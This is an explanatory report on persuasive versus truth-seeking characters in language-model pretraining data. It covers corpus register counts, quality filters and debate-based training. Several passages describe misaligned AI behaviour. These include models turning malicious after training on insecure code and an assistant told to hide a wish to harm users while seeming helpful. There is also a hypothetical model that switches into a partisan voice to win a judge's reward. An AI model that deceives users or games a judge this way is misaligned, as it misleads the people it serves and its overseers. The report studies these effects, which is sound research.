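# Persuasive and truth-seeking characters in pretraining text, and which of them a judge's reward reaches

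## What are advocate and expert characters in a language model?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. It learns this from a huge collection of documents that people wrote for purposes such as selling, campaigning, winning a case, teaching or reporting a finding, and it can then write as any of these kinds of writer would. A character, which much of the literature calls a persona, is the pattern of goals, knowledge and style that the model imitates when it does this. An advocate character chooses what to say for its effect on an audience, while an expert character says what it believes is true, including its doubts and the points it concedes.

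Suppose someone asks whether magnesium tablets help people sleep. A copywriter for a page that sells them might answer that magnesium takes part in hundreds of reactions in the body, that many adults get less than the recommended amount, and that thousands of customers report better nights. A sleep researcher might answer that the trials are few and small, that some older people with insomnia seem to have fallen asleep a little sooner, and that she would not expect much benefit for anyone who already gets enough magnesium from food. Both answers are fluent and on topic, and every statement in them may well be true.

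The training text contains answers from both advocates and experts, and a model that can't tell them apart predicts the next word badly. After "thousands of customers", a discount code is much more likely than a confidence interval. The text usually isn't labeled with the writer's purpose, so the model has to infer it from the words so far.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this on a toy encyclopedia. Its writers were split equally among three groups: one believed a set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling who wrote each one. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article still identified the writer's group 98% of the time. When Andreas set the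 internal state to the average for the first group, the network wrote that group's propositions 89% of the time.

Those authors differ in what they believe, whereas the copywriter and the sleep researcher differ in what they want from the reader and may believe exactly the same things about magnesium. Andreas's general scheme allows for this difference, because a writer's beliefs and desires together produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. The model is given only the words, but it predicts them better if it recovers some of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. The evidence for this from real text is weaker than the evidence from the toy example. Andreas draws on a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a reviewer was praising or complaining,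 with 92% accuracy. This shows that the network represented a reviewer's attitude, but not that it represented what the reviewer was trying to achieve.

### From prediction to debate

Developers call the prediction phase pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model can already work as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets the model continue the assistant's part. Post-training, which uses examples and rewards, turns it into a proper assistant. Nobody has an answer key for some questions, so the reward has to come from a judge, either a person or another model, who reads the answer and evaluates it. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that the judge approves. But a judge can only reward what looks right to the judge.

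*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to debate each other. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to maximise its own chance of winning. The paper suggests this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

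Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents arguing before a judge about where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because the agent arguing for Alaska has a reason to mention them. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

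The debate rules penalize concessions. If the agent that proposed Alaska hears about Bali and switches to Hawaii, it should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. They accept it because they are considering the end of training, when both agents already use their best arguments. For a careful specialist, however, changing her mind in public is part of the job.

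The argument for debate also doesn't specify what the agents have learned before they start debating. In the 2018 experiment from "AI safety via debate", the agents revealed pixels of handwritten digits to a weak image classifier, and with six pixels they raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Those agents had never processed any text, whereas a language model has already learned from its pretraining text to write as salespeople, debaters and teachers.

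### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest account of how the characters learned in pretraining carry over into a trained assistant. They don't claim to have originated the ideas, which go back to Andreas and others. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a great many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from films. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. More precisely, a base model has something like a probability distribution over the sorts of character the Assistant might be. Each training example acts as evidence, shifting probability toward the sorts that would have given the trained answer. Post-training can still teach new skills, and the Assistant can still vary from one conversation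 to the next.

Much of the support comes from odd patterns of generalisation. Models trained to put security holes into code went on to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A model trained on archaic bird names answered as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. In both cases the narrow habit suggests what sort of person is writing. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the models do not develop the wider ill will, presumably because following a request is not a sign of malice.

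There is also behavioural evidence, such as Claude writing "our ancestors" when it explains why humans crave sugar. Other evidence comes from inside the networks, such as a feature of GPT-4o that drives the ill will and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B and found that internal directions for traits such as "evil" emerge early in pretraining and stay stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the internal states of base models as from those of their post-trained versions.

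Much of this is explanation after the fact. If training on insecure code had not made the model malicious, a defender of the theory could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, and that the model had correctly inferred carelessness. The defender can reply that training only has to make malice more likely than before, and that security holes nobody asked for do that. This reply is reasonable, but a prediction that could have failed would be stronger evidence for the theory.

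If post-training selects from characters the base model already has, the base model ought to recognise the character behind an assistant's answers. Amram (2026) tests this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram told an assistant that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpfully, discarded every answer that looked at all suspect, and had the base model compute how probable the rest were under two headings, one describing such an assistant and one neutral. With 30 answers pooled, the comparison scored the secretly hostile assistant above the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The post-trained model that wrote the answers scored 36% when Amram asked it directly which instructions lay behind them. These were small models, and on bare number sequences the base model could not tell a secret wish to harm from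 a secret wish to befriend. A wish to persuade may well leave similar traces, but this is a guess because Amram did not test advocacy.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the underlying network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, an idea that circulates as a cartoon of a tentacled monster, the shoggoth, behind a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. One result counts against the purest form of the neutral engine view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. The model continued the text with the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's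 words and not the Assistant's. Its base model stayed near even odds over many variants of the test. In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, Anthropic also says it is unsure whether the theory will hold as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

Marks and colleagues describe a case between these extremes, a router, which is a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to what earns reward. In their example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one holds the user's attention, though none of the characters has that aim. Similarly, a model rewarded for winning debates might write as a sincere expert on one question and a fierce partisan on the next, depending on what the judge tends to like, and the advocacy would then come from the switching. This is an extrapolation from their example, not a finding, but it means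 that a transcript full of expert-sounding answers would not be enough to tell what training had produced.

### Telling an advocate from an expert

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the term "persona" vague and defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. By that definition, a barrister who argues for a client and also works on a fair-minded textbook is one persona in two situations. Studying what a judge's reward strengthens requires distinguishing those situations, so "advocate" and "expert" here name two ways of choosing statements. The same person can supply training text for both.

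If a large new trial finds that magnesium does nothing for sleep, the researcher changes their conclusion, while the copywriter keeps the same conclusion and writes less about trials and more about happy customers. If the evidence stays the same but the readers are athletes instead of insomniacs, the copywriter picks different claims, perhaps about muscles, while the researcher explains the same findings in different words. In Andreas's terms, what the expert intends to say follows mainly from beliefs, while what the advocate intends to say follows mainly from desires, together with a guess about what will persuade the reader.

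The beliefs in question are the character's rather than the model's. As Andreas points out, a model trained on people who disagree has no single set of beliefs. A character modelled on a Victorian physician can therefore be an expert in this sense and still be wrong about most of medicine.

Tone does not separate the two, and neither does truth, as the magnesium case shows when one sorts possible answers by both:

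| | Persuasive | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest: states only what the writer takes to be true** | Expert: opens with a memorable patient, then gives all the trials, the disappointing ones included. Advocate: lists real benefits and real reviews, and leaves the disappointing trials out. | Expert: a dry summary of the evidence. Advocate: a dry data sheet with only the favourable figures. |
| **Not honest: states things the writer takes to be false** | Advocate: a glowing advertisement that cites an invented trial. | Advocate: a dull technical note that denies side effects the company knows about. |

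The expert, by definition, appears only in the top row, while the advocate appears in every cell. Counting emotive words would miss an advocate who writes data sheets, and fact-checking would miss a copywriter who writes only true sentences.

Irving and colleagues hope both debaters will end up honest and persuasive, and both an advocate and an expert can be. An advocate that tells the truth only because its opponent would expose a lie may produce the same transcript as an expert that would tell the truth anyway. If the opponent is weak or the judge cannot follow the rebuttal, the advocate no longer has that reason to tell the truth, while the expert still tells it.

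### Starting weight, corpus share and salience

A character's starting weight, or prior weight, is the probability that the model writes as that character in response to a particular prompt before reward training begins. One could estimate the advocate's prior weight by sampling a thousand answers to the magnesium question and finding the fraction written as the advocate.

It is easy to confuse this with the character's share of the corpus, meaning the fraction of the training text that writers of that kind produced. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia the two agree. Each camp wrote a third of the articles, and when the trained network wrote freely, 31%, 33% and 36% of its articles matched the respective camps. But it wrote without a prompt, so nothing tilted the balance. A prompt does tilt it. If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, the odds between two characters would be

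odds of advocate to expert on a prompt = (advocate's share ÷ expert's share) × (probability of the prompt in advocate text ÷ probability of the prompt in expert text)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus contains 100 times as much expert explanation as competitive debate speech, and that a debate speech is 500 times as likely as an explanation to open with the words "This house believes". When a prompt opens with those words, the odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the debater over the expert. If those were the only two characters available, the model would answer as the debater five times in six, although debate speeches make up only about 1% of the two kinds of text combined.

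A character's salience is how readily a model produces it, which depends on the character's share of the training text, how distinct its style is and how well it fits the prompt. Andreas notes that a model does not begin an answer committed to any speaker. Each word it writes becomes evidence about who is speaking, so a distinct style still matters after the prompt ends. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Ladies and gentlemen" will probably continue as a speech.

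Real models follow the formula only roughly, and a model has often been through other post-training before debate training begins. If Marks and colleagues are right, that earlier training has already moved weight between characters, so a base model and the assistant made from it can give the characters quite different starting weights on the same prompt. The corpus share is the same for both, and researchers can estimate it by sorting documents, without running either model.

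## How much pretraining text persuades and how much explains?

Training corpora run to trillions of words, so researchers have to sort them by machine. Some sort by register, the linguists' term for a type of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as opinion, instruction or advertising. Others sort by format, such as product page or tutorial. Neither method separates advocates from experts exactly, since a product page can be fair and a neutral-looking article about a tax may come from a lobby group that opposes it. But a text's purpose is a good clue to how its writer chose what to say, so counting the texts in each category gives a rough estimate of each character's share.

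### Counting by register

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives counts of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the English part of HPLT v2, an open collection of web text from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Informational persuasion, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, has 421 billion tokens, and opinion has 416 billion. Informational description, which covers wikis and information sites, has 695 billion, and how-to instructions have 100 billion. Most of the rest is news and other narrative (545 billion), forum discussion (314 billion) and machine translation (306 billion). Speeches and interviews, which would include transcripts of organised debates, have only 32 billion.

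If persuasion and opinion count as advocacy, and description and instructions count as explanation, the totals are nearly equal, at 837 billion and 795 billion. The first total probably overstates advocacy, because the opinion register includes reviews, advice and sermons as well as polemic. A reviewer who lists what she liked and disliked about a hotel is more like the expert than the copywriter.

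Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues built the classifier behind these labels for *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (2024). They further trained an existing language model on hand-labelled web pages from a collection of 72,504 documents in 16 languages, with a scheme of 25 registers. The classifier scores each new document for every register, and Myntti and colleagues attach every register that scores above 0.4, so a page can get several labels, one or none. A page that spends six paragraphs on what magnesium does in the body and two on why to buy a particular brand may well get both the description and persuasion labels.

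Linguists call such pages hybrids, and they are common. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the corpus, reports that 23.6% of the English data has more than one label at the same threshold and 2.5% has none. Description alone accounts for 27.1%, how-to for 1.8%, persuasion for 10.8% and opinion for 5.4%. On this count, explanation (description and how-to) totals 28.9% and advocacy (persuasion and opinion) 16.2%, a ratio of nearly two to one, although the token counts were about even.

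Part of the gap may come from whether the percentages count documents or tokens. Burchell and colleagues do not say which they use, and opinion pieces tend to be long. In one hand-coded sample of English web pages, opinion blogs average about 1,600 words, and pages that describe something in order to sell it average about 660. The share of documents is the right basis for predicting what kind of document is about to start, because a long essay starts only once. The share of tokens better measures how much training a model gets in writing each register.

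The treatment of hybrids may explain more of the gap. In the table by Myntti and colleagues, the subregister for texts that describe a thing or a person has 781 billion tokens, but informational description, the register it belongs to, has only 695 billion. That would make sense if the register's total left out pages with a second main label and the subregister's total kept them. In that case the persuasion total of 421 billion tokens would also leave out every page that both informs and sells, and the true amount of selling would be higher. If the totals include hybrids, some pages count as both advocacy and explanation. Myntti and colleagues do not say which is the case. Their figures support the claim that there are similar amounts of the two kinds of text, but not a precise ratio.

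Human readers have the same difficulty. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies had four people classify each of 48,571 English web pages, most of which Google had returned for common phrases such as "is not the". The coders first decided whether a text came from speech or writing and whether several people were taking part. They then decided its purpose, such as to narrate, inform, give an opinion or present facts with intent to persuade. At least three of the four coders agreed on about 69% of the pages. By that standard, 31.2% of the pages were narrative, 14.5% informational, about 11% opinion and about 1.6% informational persuasion.

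The low figure for persuasion depends heavily on how votes are counted. All four coders saw an intent to persuade in only 216 pages, or 0.4% of the sample, but another 4,506 pages got exactly one vote for persuasion. If one vote were enough, persuasion would make up more than 10% of the sample. Coders often disagreed over whether a page was persuading or only describing or giving an opinion, which is the distinction that matters for advocates and experts. The advertisements that readers disagree about may also be the effective ones.

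Biber and colleagues also explain why their sample contains so few advertisements. They left out pages with fewer than 75 words and pages that were mostly pictures, and their software stripped the advertisements from the sides of the remaining pages. This would be a serious flaw in an estimate of what people see online, but it matters less for pretraining because corpus builders do much the same. The cleaned version of HPLT v2, for instance, drops documents under 500 characters and tries to keep only the main text of each page.

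A classifier trained on human labels is unlikely to be more certain than the people who supplied them. Burchell and colleagues report that the register classifier averages an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, of 77% on the five languages it was trained on. An earlier classifier for English, in *Register identification from the unrestricted open web*, reached 68%. With errors of this size, the difference between 421 billion and 416 billion tokens is not meaningful, but the gap between 695 billion tokens of description and 100 billion of instructions is probably real.

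### What quality filters remove

Before training on a web crawl, developers nearly always apply simple rules to remove junk and duplicates. Many then use a quality filter, a small model that scores each document, and keep only the best-scoring ones. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two widely used quality filters change the mix of text. They took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already been through the simple rules and sorted the pages into 24 formats, giving each page one label for its most prominent format.

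The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. The DCLM filter scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues used each filter to select the top 30 billion tokens. They list each format separately. The grouping below into promotional, explanatory and other formats is this report's own, and other groupings are possible.

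| Format (% of tokens) | Before quality filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News from organisations | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| "About" pages of organisations | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| **All promotional formats** | **18.8** | **8.6** | **5.1** |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
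| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| **All explanatory formats** | **11.3** | **34.4** | **21.1** |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Promotional text outweighs explanatory text by about five to three before quality filtering, but explanatory text leads by about four to one after either filter. FineWeb-Edu triples the share of explanatory text, whereas DCLM less than doubles it but removes more of the promotional text. Because the filters keep only 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, the amount of promotional text falls even more sharply than its share, and only about one promotional token in 25 passes the DCLM filter.

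The groups are rough. Wettig and colleagues count a university's course descriptions as product pages and a government agency's announcements as organisational news, although neither may be selling anything. The promotional and explanatory groups together cover only 30% of the text before filtering. Most of the rest, such as news, blogs and comments, could contain either character.

Much of the arguing on the web happens in comment sections and in nonfiction writing, which includes editorials and essays as well as profiles, obituaries and memoirs. Together they rise from 14.9% of the text to 18.1% under FineWeb-Edu and 23.4% under DCLM. FineWeb-Edu halves the share of comment sections and doubles that of nonfiction, while DCLM increases both. Politics, which Wettig and colleagues measured separately as a topic, rises from 7.9% to 8.5% under FineWeb-Edu and 12.4% under DCLM. Not all of this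 is advocacy, since a neutral account of how a bill becomes law also counts as politics. But both filters remove a much larger share of the selling than of the arguing. DCLM keeps about one in four tokens of nonfiction and one in 25 of promotional text.

This makes sense given what the filters select for. A well-written editorial has full sentences, a clear structure and plenty of information, so a rater may well find it educational, while a product page is full of prices and fragments. Scoring prose on these qualities wouldn't necessarily penalize a writer for leaving out the other side's evidence.

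Selection by human readers can have a similar effect. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (Sharoff, 2020) compares two older corpora by genre. ukWac is a plain crawl of British websites. OpenWebText, a public copy of the corpus behind GPT-2, contains pages whose links got at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. Promotion makes up 11.1% of ukWac but only 2.0% of OpenWebText, while argument rises from 19.3% to 42.0%. Information, instruction and academic writing together fall from 19.5% to 6.1%. Selection by Reddit users thus removed most of the advertising, as the quality filters do, but it also left about seven times as much argument as explanation. The corpora differ in other ways too, including their dates and countries, so the voting doesn't account for all of the difference.

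Sharoff's figures for Wikipedia give a rough check on his genre classifier. Nearly all of Wikipedia should count as information, and the classifier labels 91.3% of it that way. Some of the exceptions are understandable, such as articles on musicals that read like reviews. An error rate of roughly 9% is small compared with the difference between 19% and 42%.

Wettig and colleagues' format classifier is harder to check because its training labels come from a language model, not people. Llama 3.1 405B labelled 80,000 pages, and a much smaller model was trained to reproduce its labels. The two models agree on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement, but these figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the larger model was at least 75% confident. The remaining pages presumably include many that mix formats, such as a clinic's article on back pain that ends with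 a booking form. Even so, labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall in promotional text from 18.8% to 5.1%.

The choice of what to count matters more. If only the promotional formats count as advocacy, the odds of advocate to expert fall from about 5 to 3 before filtering to 1 to 4 after it. If all comment sections and nonfiction are added, which certainly counts too much text as advocacy, the odds are about 3 to 1 before filtering, 4 to 3 under DCLM and 3 to 4 under FineWeb-Edu. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of twelve. This is a lot of uncertainty for a corpus share, but a prompt could easily outweigh it. In the invented example of the debate speech, the opening words alone shifted the odds by a factor of 500.

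### Partisan and legal text

Political writing is a natural place to look for advocates who aren't selling a product, though a partisan writer need not be an advocate. For example, someone can argue for lower taxes from sincere belief and admit the harm to public services.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled documents from several open corpora and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They excluded each corpus's code and mathematics sections.

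| Corpus | Model trained on it | Left-leaning (% of documents) | Right-leaning (% of documents) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 6.0 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 4.5 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 6.2 |

Roughly one document in twenty is partisan, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about two to one. OLMo 3's post-training data has less partisan text, between 2.3% and 2.6%, but it is more lopsided, with four to six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

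Ceron and colleagues warn that they may be undercounting left-leaning documents. On a test set of American news articles, their classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It labeled most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. It did better on a small set of web documents, where it found 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

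The classifier could also inflate both totals by labelling neutral text as partisan, as it did with 14% of the neutral articles in the news test. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics and are surely easier to get right, but they make up so much of a corpus that rare mistakes add up. If the classifier wrongly flagged one neutral page in a hundred, those pages would account for about a sixth of all the partisan text it found in Dolma 3.

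Legal briefs are some of the purest advocacy in print, because lawyers are paid to argue for one side. A judge writing an opinion has to set out the arguments of both sides, though she also has to defend the result. A model trained on briefs would therefore learn quite a different way of arguing from one trained on opinions, even if the vocabulary and the cases were the same.

The available web counts do not separate persuasive text from explanatory text. Sharoff's classifier puts all legal text at about 0.9% of both OpenWebText and ukWac. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, the crime and law topic makes up 3.1% of the text, but this includes reports about the police. Its share falls to 2.2% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and rises to 3.3% after filtering with DCLM. Their "legal notices" format, at 0.6%, covers documents such as terms of service and privacy policies, in which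 nobody argues a case. Transcripts of court hearings belong to a separate format that also includes podcasts, lectures and film dialogue and makes up 2.5% of the text.

These figures suggest that briefs and court opinions together make up at most a few per cent of an ordinary web crawl, and possibly well under 1%. Adding an archive of case law to the crawl would raise that share, and the increase would be mainly in opinions if the archive holds courts' decisions without the lawyers' filings.

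### Persuasion inside explanatory text

Labels for whole documents miss persuasion in documents whose main purpose is something else. A medical charity may explain a disease's symptoms accurately for a thousand words and then ask for a donation. A tutorial on removing stains may recommend the brand that paid for it. Wettig and colleagues warn their labelling model that an organisation's "about" page can look like a knowledge article but "may contain self-promotion". They also define a knowledge article partly by its "objective and neutral style", which a skilled advocate can imitate.

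The opposite mistake also happens when a comment section full of insults contains one long, careful reply from an engineer who knows the subject. The whole page gets a single label, so her reply adds nothing to the explanatory total.

Labelling passages would help. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) did this for storytelling. It scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind OLMo 3, on features such as conflict, emotion and the order of events. These features varied so much within sources that choosing how much of each source to include is too coarse a way to control them. It is an open question whether this is also true of persuasion, but it seems likely, because human coders often disagreed about whether a page was informing or selling. Labelling passages could identify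 the donation appeal and the engineer's reply, but it would still be unreliable for an advocate who persuades by leaving things out, because three sentences rarely show what is missing.

Text written by language models complicates the question further. Burchell and colleagues removed only some of the machine-generated text from HPLT v2, since it is hard to detect. Most of the dataset's pages come from crawls made between 2012 and 2022, so recent chatbots can have written relatively little of it. A crawl made today would contain more chatbot text. Much of that text looks like explanation, but people also ask chatbots for sales copy and campaign letters, so its effect on the balance between persuasion and explanation is hard to predict. The DCLM filter might well favour pages written by chatbots, as it selects text that resembles conversations with GPT-4. Developers can also have models write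 new training text, in which case they choose the share of each register.

The machine translation label also obscures a text's purpose. HPLT v2 has 306 billion tokens with that label, equal to nearly three quarters of the persuasion total, and people wrote the original pages to sell, explain or argue. Advocacy and explanation are nearly even, so sorting these tokens by purpose could put either one ahead.

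These counts describe only open corpora. The leading laboratories do not publish their pretraining mixtures, and even a company that releases a model's weights may say little about the training data. Wettig and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 report mentions only briefly that the company used classifiers to reduce over-represented kinds of text.

A developer who tunes the mixture for benchmark performance would probably end up with little advertising. Wettig and colleagues tuned a mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. They trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures of formats, fitted a statistical model to predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. It contained 46.3% explanatory text and 6.8% promotional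 text. Comment sections and nonfiction fell to 10.7%, from 14.9% in the original corpus.

If the leading laboratories choose their data in similar ways, their models train on far more explanation than selling. The amount of arguing is harder to guess, because the DCLM filter raises the share of formats that contain it, while the benchmark-tuned mixture lowers that share.

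## Does changing the mix of text change the characters a model plays?

The shares of advertising and explanation in a corpus matter here only if changing them would change the characters a model plays. In an early attempt to connect the two, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model can separate truth from falsehood when its training text comes from both health agencies and conspiracy sites, with no labels showing which to believe.

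Joshi and colleagues build on Andreas's idea that a model infers who is writing. Writers who tend to be right may also share other traits, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can then treat them as one group, even if one writes about vaccines and another about tax. Joshi and colleagues call what the group shares a truthful persona. If the model infers this persona from a question, it answers as a member of the group would. The hypothesis also implies that a model can't do this if truthful writers share no features it can detect.

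"Truthful" here means consistent with what most experts in a field accept. A copywriter who lists only real benefits is truthful in this sense, so the truthful persona is broader than the expert character.

### Generalising from truthful writers

Joshi and colleagues first looked for the persona inside Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded its internal state before it began to answer. A linear classifier trained on those states predicted whether the answer would be true, with an F1 score of about 65% at best. The classifier did no better than guessing when it used states from the standard instruction that preceded every question, and it improved as the model processed more of the question. Joshi and colleagues think the signal is probably the question's style or a false assumption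 in it. For example, someone who asks which personality goes with a blood type assumes that the two are linked.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. Knowing that blood type does not affect personality does not help answer a question about climate, so the model must have learned something more general than facts. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. A quarter of the training examples worked as well as the full set, which suggests that training mostly brought out something the model already had.

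Training on true answers may have brought out something simpler than a truthful character, though. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by learning to contradict the question. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So there is stronger evidence that a habit of falsehood spreads than that a habit of truth does.

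Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny network on invented arithmetic so they could control who wrote what. Each operator symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so the same symbol between 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. Every equation began with the name of its source. Three sources used all four operators, and another four used only three. The researchers tested how the network completed equations that began with one of those four names and used the missing operator.

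In one version, two of the three full sources were right about nearly everything and the third was wrong about nearly everything. The network then gave right answers for a new source that had been reliable so far and wrong answers for one that had been unreliable. In the other version, each full source was right about only two operators, with little overlap between sources. The network gave wrong answers about the fourth operator even for a new source that had been right about the other three, because the full source most similar to it was wrong about the fourth. Both versions contained right answers for every operator, so including true statements was not enough to make the network answer correctly for a reliable source.

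This suggests that the distribution of honest writing among writers matters, as well as the total amount. A thousand reviewers who are candid about novels but promotional about gadgets they got for free may do less to establish an expert character than a hundred who are candid about everything. But this is a large extrapolation from a network with seven sources, each identified by name.

The arithmetic network also seems to have computed both the true and the false answer before giving one. Just before it answered, linear readouts recovered the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever source it was writing for. The same method recovered the result of an unrelated operation less than half the time. If large models work similarly, a model writing as the copywriter may still have the sleep researcher's answer available, and later training would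 only have to change which answer it gives.

Later work supports the idea that narrow training can spread through a character. The models trained on insecure code changed in the same way as Alpaca did after training on false answers, but they became malicious rather than just getting more facts wrong. Text can also shape a character by describing it. Marks and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of "the assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. A developer can therefore change the mix by adding text written by honest people or text that describes an honest character.

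### Labelling the source

Joshi and colleagues mention that a model might also learn whom to believe from fact-checking sites, which attach verdicts to a small number of claims. The model could use those verdicts to group true and false statements. A developer could extend this idea by starting every training document with a label for its register, like those in HPLT v2, or for its writer's interests.

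In the formula for the odds between two characters, a label would count as part of the prompt. If "textbook" always comes before explanation and never before advertising, a prompt that starts with "textbook" would strongly favour the expert. This would hold however much of the corpus each kind of text makes up, so the developer would not need to delete anything.

The arithmetic experiment suggests a limit to this. Every equation had a source label, but the network still failed to generalise when the truthful sources had no pattern in common. Labels for kinds of writer should work better than individual names, because writers of the same kind share a label. But if a classifier mislabels a lobby group's article about a tax as information, the model learns that trustworthy writers produce this sort of advocacy. An expert character that depends on a label may also fail to appear when a user's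 question doesn't have one.

### Political stances in data and models

With real corpora, the simplest approach is to compare what the text favours with what the model favours. Ceron and colleagues did this for eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They gave models 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement had 72 combinations of wording and instruction, and each model answered each one 30 times. For each issue this gave a score between −1 for steady opposition and 1 for steady support. The corpus score used the same scale:

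stance of the corpus = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

Across seven pairs of model and dataset, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.88. Five pairs involve versions of OLMo 3, whose base model already correlated at 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus. The lowest correlation was 0.66 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

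Each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each issue, so even the high ones are imprecise. The interval for Falcon 2, for instance, runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora all lean the same way, and their average correlation with each other is 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the second, even if the model never trained on it. The comparison therefore can't show that a model got its views from its own training text. Showing that would require two models trained on corpora with different leanings. Ceron and colleagues themselves describe the link they found as associative, not causal.

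Pythia departed from the general pattern. It leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while the other models leaned against restriction, even though the corpora all leaned the same way on each issue.

A campaigner who leaves out the costs of environmental protection and an economist who estimates them could get the same stance score. So even proof that changing the mix of text changes a model's stance score would not show whether it changes the characters the model plays.

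### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained separate models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a single register for up to 100 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The models trained on persuasion, lyrics and machine translation had the three lowest averages, and all three did worse than random guessing on a set of hard science questions. The opinion model came fourth among the single-register models, ahead of the models trained on narrative and on the whole informational register. A model trained on the corpus's natural mix beat every model trained on a single main register.

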